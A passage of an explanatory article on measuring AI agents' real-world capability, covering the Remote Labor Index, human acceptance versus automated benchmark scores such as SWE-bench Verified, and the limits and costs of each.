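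The average also leaves out some work that agents can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average can stay at 65% while agents take over more of the job.

### The Remote Labor Index

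*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) scores agents by whether their work is accepted. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, any necessary files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours.

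Trained evaluators and subject experts compare the agent's work with the professional's. The agent's work passes only if it meets the brief at least as well and a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried detailed lists of requirements for each project, but an agent's work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They now ask evaluators for one overall judgement with a written explanation. Because a pass or fail shows little about agents that nearly always fail, evaluators also compare pairs of agents and decide whose work is closer to completing the project.

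Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. But agents failed almost every project, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects. About six months later, the best results were still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) highlighted a significant increase reported by the Center for AI Safety, one of the index's creators. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

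An agent that matches a professional on 41.3% of these projects may not be able to do 41.3% of freelance work, because the index excludes physical work, projects that require talking to a client, and work such as search-engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear. The evaluators also have no money at stake. A paying client might be pickier, or might accept a weaker logo for a tenth of the price.

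Human review is also slow to repeat. If an evaluator spent 20 minutes on each of the 230 projects in the private test set, reviewing one agent would take about 77 hours, and reviewing the next version would take another 77. METR published its study of maintainers in March 2026, but the newest model in it dated from September 2025, so the finding that maintainers refused about half of the passing patches may be out of date for current agents.

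### Can a narrow score still track progress?

METR doesn't argue for abandoning benchmarks. A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified means that an agent's patches passed particular tests on 60% of 500 known problems. A developer can use the score to check whether this week's agent fixes more of those problems than last week's. It doesn't measure the share of software problems that the agent can resolve without help.

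The score can also track progress towards acceptable work, if acceptance rises with it. In the study of maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both test scores and acceptance, but the two measures ranked the models in between differently. Acceptance seemed to rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When the researchers included only models that had led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The data therefore can't show whether the gap is growing.

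The gap may grow because developers train models with automatic rewards, so models may improve fastest at whatever a program can check. METR raised this possibility in 2025, and added that model judges could narrow the gap if they provided useful rewards for qualities such as clear documentation. But rising scores on the Remote Labor Index show that agents have also improved quickly at work that people have to grade. Import AI argues for tracking how quickly agents improve on such tests.

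A team could review a sample of passing work to estimate how much of it users would accept, then rely on the cheaper automatic score between reviews. But it would have to repeat the review whenever it changed models. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, and a team that applied one model's acceptance rate to the other would have missed most of the difference that maintainers saw.
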